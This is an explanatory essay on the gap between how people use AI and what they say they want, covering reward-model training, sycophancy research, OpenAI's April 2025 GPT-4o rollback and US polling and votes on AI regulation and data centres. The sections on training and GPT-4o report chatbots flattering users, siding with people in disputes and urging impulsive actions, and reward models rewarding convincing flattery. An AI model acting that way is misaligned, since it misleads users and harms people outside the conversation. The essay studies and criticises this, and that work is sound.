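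Researchers could test whether AI traps its users by asking students on a university course the three TikTok questions. They would ask each student how much she would have to be paid to give up AI for a term by herself, how much if her classmates were also being paid to stop, and how much she would pay or accept for the whole class to stop. A student who wants $40 to give it up alone but would pay $10 for a class without AI is in a trap, while one who wants $40 whether she stops alone or with the whole class simply likes using AI. The researchers could compare courses that grade students against each other with courses that grade them against a fixed standard. If competition drives AI use, students graded against each other should value a class without AI more.

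Enforcement would be harder than with TikTok, where the researchers planned to visit profiles and collect screenshots of app use. A student can use a chatbot on a friend's laptop, and people already have practice hiding their AI use because of the social penalty for it. If students expect their classmates to cheat, they will pay little for a promise that everyone will stop, and the trap will look smaller than it is. Supervised, handwritten exams would help, because a student who had secretly used AI all term would benefit less from it during the exam.

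## User feedback and stated judgement as targets for training AI

A student who uses AI only because her classmates do may still click the thumbs-up button when it writes her a good essay. The company learns from that click that she liked the answer, but not that she would rather the whole class stopped using AI. Companies train their systems partly on signals like this, so misreading what users want can change how a chatbot treats hundreds of millions of people.

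### How ratings shape a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text, and trains it further on good sample answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts. Together they serve as a proxy for the *alignment target*, the standard of good behaviour that a developer trains its system to meet.

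People can't rate every answer in training, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's ratings. In the most common method, people compare two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. The reward model learns to give each answer a score *r* so that the chance of a person preferring A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If people prefer a flattering answer to a frank one 60% of the time, the flattering answer scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

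Training can turn that small difference into a large one. Developers typically limit how far the model may drift from its starting point. In theory, the model does best under this limit by multiplying the odds of each answer by e^(r/β), where a smaller β means a looser limit. Suppose the model starts out flattering people half the time and β is 0.1. The odds of flattery become e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58 to 1, so the model flatters people in about 98% of its answers, even though raters preferred frankness 40% of the time.

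These numbers are invented, but Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* mentions a 2023 study in which Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, found that reward models often gave higher scores to convincingly written flattery.

Users can give feedback at different times. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit her job might rate the answer within seconds, return with another question next week, and decide a year later whether the advice was good. The rating mostly reflects how the answer felt to read. Her return shows that she found the chatbot worth using again, though habit or her employer may have played a part. Only her later verdict takes the consequences into account, and companies rarely collect it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that standard preference training uses preferences fixed at the time developers collect the data, so the deployed model keeps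 following them even if people later change their minds.

### Longer visits that are worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, although the guest is hoping he'll put it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

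In their model, a user views posts or videos one at a time. With probability *p*, an item appeals to her impulsive side, and she moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise her reflective side decides whether to stay. Each item is worth *v* to her reflective side until she has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *q* that she still wants more. Viewing an item also takes time that she could have spent on something worth *W*. On average, a visit then gives:

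items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

reflective value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first part of each formula covers the items she wants to see. The second covers the items she views after she has had enough, each of which makes her worse off by *W*. The table uses *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Content | Items viewed per visit | Reflective value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (*p* = 0, *q* = 0.8) | 5 | 5 |
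| More tempting (*p* = 0.75, *q* = 0.8) | 8 | 2 |
| Satisfying for longer (*p* = 0, *q* = 0.875) | 8 | 8 |
| As tempting as she will put up with (*p* = 0.83, *q* = 0.8) | 10 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits would judge both changes from 5 items to 8 equally successful, but one makes the user better off and the other makes her worse off. If the platform keeps making its content more tempting, her visits get longer until they are worth nothing to her. If it makes the content any more tempting than that, she stops visiting, and the platform would struggle to explain why because her visits had been getting longer.

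In this model, making content more tempting can help users up to a point if the more tempting items are also more valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the user's reflective side decides whether to visit, so a user who keeps coming back must expect to gain something. But she would come back whether she expected to gain a lot or a little, so even many months of regular use is weak evidence of how much good the product does her.

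The model fits a chatbot less well than a social media feed. A chatbot could keep people engaged much as a feed does, by ending every answer with an intriguing offer to continue. But a long conversation may also mean that the chatbot is helping with a hard problem, and a very short one may mean that the user got the right answer straight away. The model also assumes that the user's reflective side is right about what the user wants. Experiments in which people choose to limit their own phone use support that assumption for some users, but not necessarily for those who enjoy wasting an evening.

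### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking matched what its users said they wanted. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would do things like reply, retweet or linger. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

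The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the latest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Participants liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. People's behaviour and stated preferences therefore conflicted mainly over politics, which an engineer looking only at the overall averages could easily have missed.

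The researchers then ranked each user's tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the ten the algorithm chose, but mostly because the new ranking removed tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When asked what they want to see, people may therefore choose to hear less from those they disagree with.

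Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without political hostility. This greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. But users hadn't asked for this standard, so someone else had to decide that hostility was undesirable.

The exercise could only reorder about twenty tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had already picked for engagement. With a larger pool of tweets, users might have welcomed polite ones from the other side. Saying yes or no to twenty tweets involves little deep reflection, so the study shows the limits of quick stated preferences more than of considered ones.

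### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially judged that each change had looked useful separately, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

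Before its release, the update did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", though their concerns were more about its tone and style than about flattery. No test measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' apparent approval, and it released the update.

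Besides flattering people, the new model encouraged their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later described the release as "the wrong call". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It added that no single default could suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

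Users as well as experts recognised the problem. OpenAI's monitoring after the release included user feedback, and Губайловский writes in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report, that users complained of a chatbot that raved about all their ideas, even harmful ones. The test users' ratings had missed the problem, but it became clear after a few days of use by far more people. Users who had time to notice a pattern, and a way to describe it in words, gave better evidence than thumbs-up ratings did.

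The case is weaker evidence about thumbs-up ratings in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Its account gives no figures for how much each change contributed or how strongly the test users preferred the update. The company changed its procedures, promising to hold back a release over concerns like the testers', even when A/B tests look good.

### Whether people want flattery

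Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people respond to a flattering chatbot. They first compared 11 AI models with human advisers. On general requests for advice, humans who took a clear position endorsed what the asker had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models' rate was about 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had ruled against all of these posters, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

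In one of three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers about 9% higher, trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A company that trained its chatbot on any of these last three measures would have made it more flattering.

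In another experiment, participants read the same advice labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. They trusted the advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much. Someone can therefore truthfully tell a pollster that she doesn't trust AI and still let it talk her out of apologising to her sister. That also hurts her sister, who has no way to rate the advice.

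These experiments don't show that people prefer flattery to balanced advice. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they instructed the unflattering chatbot in the live conversations to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would probably find such a chatbot unpleasant, and some participants would have been right to reject its verdict. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because participants often took neutral answers as agreement.

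Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found more reassuring results with 1,500 people. Participants made decisions in ten of 30 tasks, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and then some discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for the person's leaning than one against it. Yet on average the conversations moved people's choices away from their initial leanings. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also made people more accurate. It seems to have given them enough useful information to outweigh its bias.

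The researchers gave other participants a chatbot that had been instructed to be even more sycophantic. People found it less useful and less enjoyable. There was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again, as measured by a choice that could affect which chatbot they got later. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already flatter people about as much as people like.

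The two studies are compatible. People may want to be told they were right in a quarrel but want good information about an investment. They may also prefer some agreement to condemnation without wanting ever more of it. If so, training on user ratings would make chatbots too agreeable, but only up to a point, and most of all in personal conversations. Neither study followed people long enough to show whether they tire of flattery.

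The evidence also conflicts on whether models are becoming more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models and found no clear trend over time. In November 2026, Губайловский reported on a study in which Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague used prompts from earlier papers on AI's flaws to test 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the 50 quirks they tested had practically disappeared from newer models, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown stronger. The studies used different prompts, so a model could have improved in one kind of conversation while getting worse in another.

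### How developers train against flattery

Removing thumbs-up ratings from training wouldn't be enough to stop sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. Every base model deferred to false claims in a prompt, before any training on preferences. Giving up a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every version that had gone through later training. Developers may therefore need separate remedies for the two behaviours.

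For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic used software to search a million conversations for people asking what to do in their own lives, and found about 38,000. The software classified Claude's answers as sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships. Relationship conversations were 12% of the 38,000 but about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 / 0.09). Sycophancy was also twice as common when the user argued back, at 18% against 9%.

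Anthropic then invented relationship problems in which the user pushes back in the ways that had tended to work. Claude wrote two answers to each, and a second copy of Claude graded them against its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Users' thumbs ratings instead supplied conversations for testing. Clicking the button shares a conversation with Anthropic, which picked out cases where older models had been sycophantic and had new models continue them. In these tests, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in conversations about relationships.

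Anthropic acknowledges that it can't attribute the improvement to this training, because much else changed between the two models. Claude also did the grading in both the training and the measurements, so any blind spot that the copies share could have gone unnoticed.

Training a model to resist its users can also go too far. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user pressure eight widely used models over several messages, and scored sycophancy separately from whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings. In one example, a user who believes the earth is flat has just been humiliated for saying so. A good answer tells him that the earth is round and is kind about the humiliation. The models tended to give in under sustained pressure, and became cold and dismissive when told to put accuracy first.

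### Reflection, roles and public input

If quick ratings are a poor target, developers could aim for what users would want on reflection. They might ask people a month later whether the advice helped, or show a user who asked about an argument with her sister the sister's side before asking her to rate the chatbot's answer. Suppose 70% of users give flattering answers a thumbs-up and 60% give frank answers one, but a month later 40% stand by the flattering advice and 65% by the frank advice. A company that asked a small sample of users again could learn which kinds of thumbs-up users still agree with later, and give the rest less weight. Milli and colleagues mention similar work, including a method that uses passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with what users say they want.

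Reflective judgements have their own problems. Many people won't answer a survey about a conversation they had last month, and those who do may differ from those who don't. A person who took bad advice may defend it because she acted on it. Her informed preference also depends on what information she gets, so the company would influence her answer by choosing what to show her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), argue that preferences are the wrong target. They dispute the idea that rational people simply try to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and point out that the standard economic theory of rational choice has no test for which preferences are acceptable. For example, a user who wants help humiliating a former partner may have consistent preferences. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role, such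 as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them.

Standards for a role handle some hard cases well. A tutor who writes a student's essay the night before it is due gives her what she wants that night, but is being a bad tutor. Such standards can also protect people who aren't part of the conversation, such as the sister.

Ratings could still be useful under this approach. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* explains that paid raters comparing two answers are arguably judging which answer is better of its kind, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. But the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that asking about quality isn't enough. Participants rated flattering advice as higher quality, while uninvolved Reddit users had sided against the posters in similar disputes. A company that wants to know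 whether advice is good may have to ask people with nothing to gain from it.

The proposal is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a doctor or lawyer, whose professions have spent generations working out what they owe people. The same chatbot might be both a tutor and a confidant, and people disagree about what each role should involve. Negotiating standards with everyone affected would also be slow, and the proposal needs a way to decide when the parties can't agree.

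Two developers have asked the public how AI should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions. Anthropic turned the most widely supported rules into a constitution and trained a model on it. That model showed less social bias than one trained on a constitution written by the company, and was about as capable.

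OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed over 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with the Model Spec, OpenAI's existing document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the Model Spec about 80% of the time, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Longterm Wiki reports that OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

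An 80% agreement rate is hard to interpret because it depends on which questions the company asked. Most people will agree that a chatbot should be honest, so a survey with many such questions would produce high agreement even if people were split on every controversial question. The company also had the final say on every proposal. Collective Constitutional AI gave participants more influence, since their suggestions became the rules, though Anthropic still chose how to use those rules in training.

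### What behaviour is still good for

A rule the public supports may do very little to determine what a chatbot should say in a particular case. People can agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind and still disagree about what it should tell someone who has written a bad novel. Raters judge actual answers, and their ratings can reflect distinctions they would struggle to put into words.

Behavioural data is also much more plentiful. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to figures that Conlon and Schwardmann cite. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a survey of 1,000 people will probably include nobody who has met it, but about 90,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users will have. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. However, if people give flattery too many thumbs-up, collecting more ratings will measure that bias more precisely but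 won't correct it.

People may also describe themselves as they would like to be. Many might like the idea of a chatbot that challenges their opinions, but using one every day takes patience. If someone asks for blunt criticism and then switches it off within a week, the company learns something it couldn't learn from her survey answer. She may have overestimated how much criticism she wanted, or she may still want it but have given in to a momentary impulse to avoid it. Asking her which it was would help, as would letting her choose the setting in advance.

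Expert judgement also needs checking against behaviour. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict how the chatbot in their study would affect people's decisions, and 82% expected it to push people further in the direction they were already leaning. On average, it did the opposite. A company relying only on those predictions might have made its chatbot more combative to fix a problem that didn't appear in those tasks.

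Developers can use ratings to find faults without training the model to maximise them, as Anthropic did with the conversations users shared. That avoids turning a slight preference for flattery into constant flattery, but the feedback still comes only from people who use the product. It leaves out other people who may object to what AI is doing to their jobs or their children's schools.

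## Voting and regulation: what people want as consumers and as citizens

People who never rate a chatbot's answers can still vote on rules for the company that makes it. When their votes conflict with how they use AI, lawmakers have to decide how much weight to give each.

### The argument from use to light regulation

In *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026), an episode of The a16z Show, the investor Marc Andreessen says polls show American voters in "a total panic" about AI, while their revealed preferences show they are all using it. His examples include people who paste an argument with a partner into ChatGPT or send it a photo of a skin condition. He thinks people get heated when asked for their opinion but are calmer and more rational in what they do, so their behaviour will prevail. The episode's summary also describes state-level regulation, with more than 1,200 bills nationwide,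 as a threat to American competitiveness. Andreessen's firm, a16z, invests in AI companies, so he has a stake in the outcome.

In a law article that looks back to the printing press and the elevator, Dickinson argues that it is "the future that needs protection from the law". The International Center for Law & Economics warns that excessive regulation can hold back innovation, weaken competition and harm consumers. It favours a single national framework over differing state laws.

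The case against basing AI regulation on polls is serious. Nobody has to use a chatbot, and about half of American adults don't. Those who do can often tell within minutes whether an answer helped, and many come back. They also know their own lives better than a legislator does. They give up nothing by answering a poll, and their answers may reflect recent headlines. A law based on the polls could therefore take away something people have shown they value, to prevent harms they fear but haven't experienced.

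The claim that everyone uses AI is an exaggeration, though. In *No, everyone is not using AI for everything*, Gabriel Weinberg (blogging as yegg, 2026), founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, points out that most people who have tried AI use it only occasionally. He cites Gallup figures showing that 31% of Generation Z use it monthly or every few months and 19% never use it.

American drivers bought leaded petrol for decades before the government phased it out, but their purchases didn't show whether they accepted the lead it put in other people's blood. Inspections may also be part of why people feel safe in elevators.

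People don't always like the products they use. Many of the students who used TikTok would have paid to shut it down on their campus. Thelot's a16z essay, described in 404 Media's *a16z Says You Actually Love Social Media, Enshittification Isn't Real*, argues that people who claim to be trapped on a platform they hate are making excuses for staying, but that makes it hard to explain why students would pay to have the platform shut down.

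### How someone can use AI and vote to limit it

Imagine a town of 100 people where each person who uses AI gains 5 but makes every resident, users included, lose 0.1. The gain might be time saved, and the loss a slightly tougher job market. If *n* people use AI, each user ends up with 5 − 0.1*n* and each non-user with −0.1*n*. Whatever the others do, a resident who starts using AI adds 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 to her own total. So all 100 use it, and each ends up with 5 − 10 = −5, whereas each would have 0 if nobody used it.

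Everyone in this town can use AI every day and vote to ban it without contradicting themselves. Usage records showing universal adoption and a referendum showing universal opposition would both be accurate.

The case for a ban depends on the size of the harm. Each user gains 5 and causes the town a total harm of 10, or 0.1 per person. If the harm were 0.05 per person, the gain and the total harm would be equal. At 0.04, everyone would have a net gain of 1, and a ban would make them all worse off. People would use AI just as much at 0.04 as at 0.1, so a legislator couldn't tell from usage records whether the town would be better off without it. A poll wouldn't show this either if residents misjudged the harm.

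The example also assumes that everyone gains and loses equally, that the harm grows in proportion to use, and that the only possible rule is a ban that costs nothing to enforce. Suppose instead that 50 residents gain 15 each from AI and the other 50 gain 5, and that each user again does 0.1 of harm to every resident. If everyone uses AI, the first group ends at +5 and the second at −5. If the town charges each user 10 and shares the money equally among all residents, only the first group keeps using AI. Its members gain 15, pay 10, lose 5 to the harm and get 5 back, so they stay at +5. The second group loses 5 to the harm and gets 5 back, so it rises from −5 to 0. A ban would leave everyone at 0, so the charge is better for the first group and no worse for the second.

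Votes can also lead to the wrong rule. If the harm is 0.04 and only 40 people use AI, each of the 60 non-users loses 1.6 and has reason to vote for a ban. They would win, although the town as a whole gains 40 from AI (40 × 5 − 40 × 4).

As both consumers and voters, the people in this town want a higher total for themselves. The philosopher Mark Sagoff drew a different distinction in the 1980s. He asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many said they would visit the resort, and few wanted to hike in the valley, but they overwhelmingly opposed building the resort. Sagoff argued that people pursue their own wants as consumers, while as citizens they judge what their community ought to do. Similarly, someone may use a chatbot at work and object to AI in parole hearings, even though she never expects to face one.

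On Sagoff's view, we would be wrong to treat the students' interest in skiing as their vote on the resort. But citizens' judgements can also be unwise. People can be as badly informed about a policy as about a product, and they have less reason to learn about the policy, since one vote rarely changes the result.

### What users and non-users want from government

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In the March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, 74% said the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI, including 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans, while 13% said it is. A year earlier, 69% said it wasn't doing enough.

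The survey behind Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, conducted in February and March, let people answer that government does too much, an option Quinnipiac did not offer. Only 8% chose it, while 65% said too little and 26% said about right. Even among people who expect AI's impact on the country to be very positive, 43% said too little, though 53% said about right. That group is only 7% of the sample, or roughly 90 people, so its figures are imprecise.

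The Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated the question in June and July and broke down the answers by how often people had used AI in the past month. It classed people who had used AI many times or almost every day as heavy users, and those who had used it less often as light users.

| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's impact on the country to be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
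| Say government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Say government has done about the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Say government has done too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users are much less pessimistic about AI than non-users, but nearly as likely to want more regulation. Among light users, who made up 45% of adults, 70% thought government had done too little, as did 63% of heavy users, who made up 34% of adults. So about 53% of all adults (0.45 × 70 + 0.34 × 63) had used AI in the past month and thought government had done too little. Only 6% of heavy users complain of too much regulation, though Andreessen's argument suggests they would be the group most likely to do so.

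Marquette Law School Poll's *New Marquette Law School national survey finds high approval of Iran cease-fire* (2026), which also covered AI, found that 60% of people who had used an AI app in the past month called AI's development bad for society, compared with 85% of those who hadn't. Since 61% of adults had used one, about 37% of all adults had used AI and thought its development was bad for society. The published results include only "good" and "bad" answers, and a middle option would probably have lowered the shares answering "bad".

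RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Fox News poll from January in which 59% said AI was moving too quickly, 33% at the right pace and 6% too slowly.

Distrust of the people in charge of AI may explain why so many users want rules for a tool they like. Quinnipiac University asked respondents whether the people and organisations leading AI's development represent their interests. 5% said yes, 47% said no and 46% didn't know enough to say. Among those who know a great deal about AI, 64% said no.

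People are less sure which level of government should lead on regulating AI. Only 1% of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's respondents had no view on whether government has done too little, but 33% weren't sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Most of the rest chose the federal government, which the International Center for Law & Economics also favors.

### Polls that mention a cost

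People can easily support regulation when a poll mentions no drawback. Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, reports a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project in which 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. A Politico article reposted by JL (2025) says Gallup found that 80% want AI regulated even if that means slower growth. If the two questions are otherwise comparable, mentioning slower growth reduced support by 17 points but still left a large majority.

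In the summer survey by Rutgers, 59% of respondents chose strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% chose minimal regulation to promote innovation.

But "slower growth" and "innovation" are vague sacrifices, and people may assume that someone else would make them. Researchers could instead tell randomly chosen groups that a safety rule would add $2, $10 or $30 a month to the price of a chatbot, or delay new models by three months. If support collapsed at $10, the 80% figure would be a poor guide to policy.

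People also worry about regulation itself. FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), a poll for a free-speech organisation, found that 72% are at least somewhat concerned about everyday use of AI and 72% about the government regulating it, so at least 44% must be concerned about both. In the Fox News poll that RealClearPolling cites, 36% were confident that the federal government can regulate AI properly. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that people want lawmakers to rein in AI but trust neither party to do it.

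These doubts about the government support the case for light rules better than heavy use of AI does. Someone who thinks AI needs rules may still reasonably oppose a particular bill because she expects the government to botch it.

Readers can also see too much hostility in the polls. *What the public really thinks about AI* criticises commentators who treated one Pew result as proof that the public loathes AI. In that survey, 17% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country and 35% a negative one, while about half gave neither answer. The article accepts that voters are worried and want more regulation.

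The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey that showed voters statements about AI without naming who had made them. Voters agreed most with Pope Leo XIV, followed by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator. They agreed less with two industry figures, Andreessen and OpenAI's Sam Altman, and with David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. The result depends on which statements the institute picked, since even a critic of AI could agree with a bland remark by Altman.

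A deliberative poll would be a better test of whether people still support regulation after considering it closely. Researchers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefings and time to discuss the subject with one another and question experts, and then survey them again. *Understanding Americans’ Views on AI*, by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, describes a study that partly resembles this. More than 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online tool on which people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 87,317 votes on about 150 statements from the organisers and 1,000 from participants, with the average person voting on 77, or about 7%. Participants could raise issues a pollster might have missed, but they didn't have to answer one another's objections.

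### Votes on data centres

Opposition to AI has gone furthest over data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November 2026. They approved five full bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

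Unlike poll answers, these votes had consequences. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) notes that data centres can bring jobs, investment and property tax revenue. A town that turns them away gives these up, but an individual voter risks much less. If a data centre would cut her taxes by $500 and her vote has a one-in-5,000 chance of deciding the result, voting against it costs her 10 cents on average.

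The 41 places weren't typical of the country either. Ohio had 21 of the contests, and measures tend to reach the ballot where residents are already fighting a project. But opposition is also common outside those places. A Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell cites found that 71% of Ohioans favour a temporary ban on new data centres. Nationally, the Marquette Law School Poll found that the share who think the costs of data centres outweigh their benefits rose from 62% in January to 69% in April. Mentioning Google and Meta to half the sample made no statistically significant difference.

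People who oppose data centres may not want less AI. When Quinnipiac University asked opponents about three possible reasons, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise, all of which could also be objections to a factory. But opinions of AI matter. In the Marquette Law School Poll, 83% of people who think AI is bad for society said the costs of data centres outweigh the benefits, while 62% of those who think it is good said the benefits outweigh the costs.

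A town that bans data centres can still use chatbots, because the computers can be somewhere else. Suppose a data centre brings a benefit of 1 to each of ten towns but a harm of 3 to the town that hosts it. The host would lose 2 overall, so it votes no, although the ten towns together would gain 7. If every town votes no, they all lose a service they wanted. Local votes can therefore exaggerate opposition to AI, just as individual use can exaggerate support for it.

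### Whether AI moved votes in the midterms

Analysts disagree about how much AI mattered in the congressional elections held on the same day, which the Democrats won by a wide margin. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) argues that opposition to data centres helped shape key races and that political groups backing faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026), a critic of the industry, counts AI among the biggest losers of the night. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks AI didn't decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

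The polling supports Hashim. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, who found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. But when Buchanan's firm asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

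Even if only 1% of voters choose a candidate because of AI, they could decide a close race. If they split four to one, the winner's margin changes by 0.6 points. Candidates seem to have thought the subject worth raising. Merchant quotes a report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centres central to a successful Senate campaign. But Democrats also won many races where AI was barely an issue, so his victory doesn't show that the issue helped him.

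A voter who chooses a candidate based on the cost of living may still firmly want AI regulated, even if it is a lower priority for her, but she has only one vote to cover both issues. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the same event as Buchanan that the voters he heard felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. They weren't angry about one specific thing AI was doing, so a legislator would find it hard to turn their concern into a bill.

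### Matching the rule to the reason people use AI

If people use AI despite their doubts for different reasons, no single rule will suit all of them.

| Reason for the gap | Remedy that fits | Where the remedy falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation | An opt-out that works, with outside checks | People under pressure can't afford to use it |
| Weak attitudes | Deliberation before lawmakers act on polls | It delays action on harms people already understand |
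| Situational pressure | A rule that binds everyone at once | It may take a useful tool from people who chose it freely |
| Uncertainty about consequences | Better information and a chance to reconsider | It does little for people who know the risks and feel powerless |
| Informed trade-off | Restraint | It leaves harm to other people untouched |

In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman suggests that many people view AI negatively because they feel it is being forced on them, though many also use it voluntarily. An off switch for AI features in search engines and office software would help people who don't want them, while keeping them available to those who do. It wouldn't help an employee whose manager expects her to leave the AI on. She would need a rule for the whole workplace, or at least one that protects people who refuse.

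Disclosure is the most popular remedy in the Rutgers survey. About three-quarters of Americans want employers, companies and schools to say when AI evaluates workers, customers or students, and fewer than 6% disagree. But a jobseeker who learns that software will score her application can't do much with that information if every employer uses similar software. A right to have a person review the decision might help her more.

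Privacy researchers disagree about how well information can protect people. Many privacy laws rely on notice and choice, under which a company tells people what it will do with their data and treats their agreement as permission. Athey and colleagues doubt this works, because a chart comparing the options barely helped students at MIT. Cofone thinks people's apparent inconsistency comes mainly from uncertainty, so recommends more transparency and a right to revise earlier choices.

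The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different moments. A chart that does little for a student in a hurry to sign up might be useful six months later, once she knows what she has told the company. But a right to revise helps only people who come back to use it, and most don't, which is largely why defaults are powerful. And if a company has already trained a model on someone's conversations, deleting the records won't by itself remove what the model learned. Both limits are reasons to make the private setting the default and ask people to opt in. That protects those who never look at the settings, and the others can still opt in with a click.

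Better privacy choices would not help people affected by someone else's use of AI. An illustrator who loses work to an image generator never agreed to its terms, so she has no earlier choice to change. For harms like hers, lawmakers face a decision closer to that of the town of 100, and they need an estimate of the harm more than another count of users.

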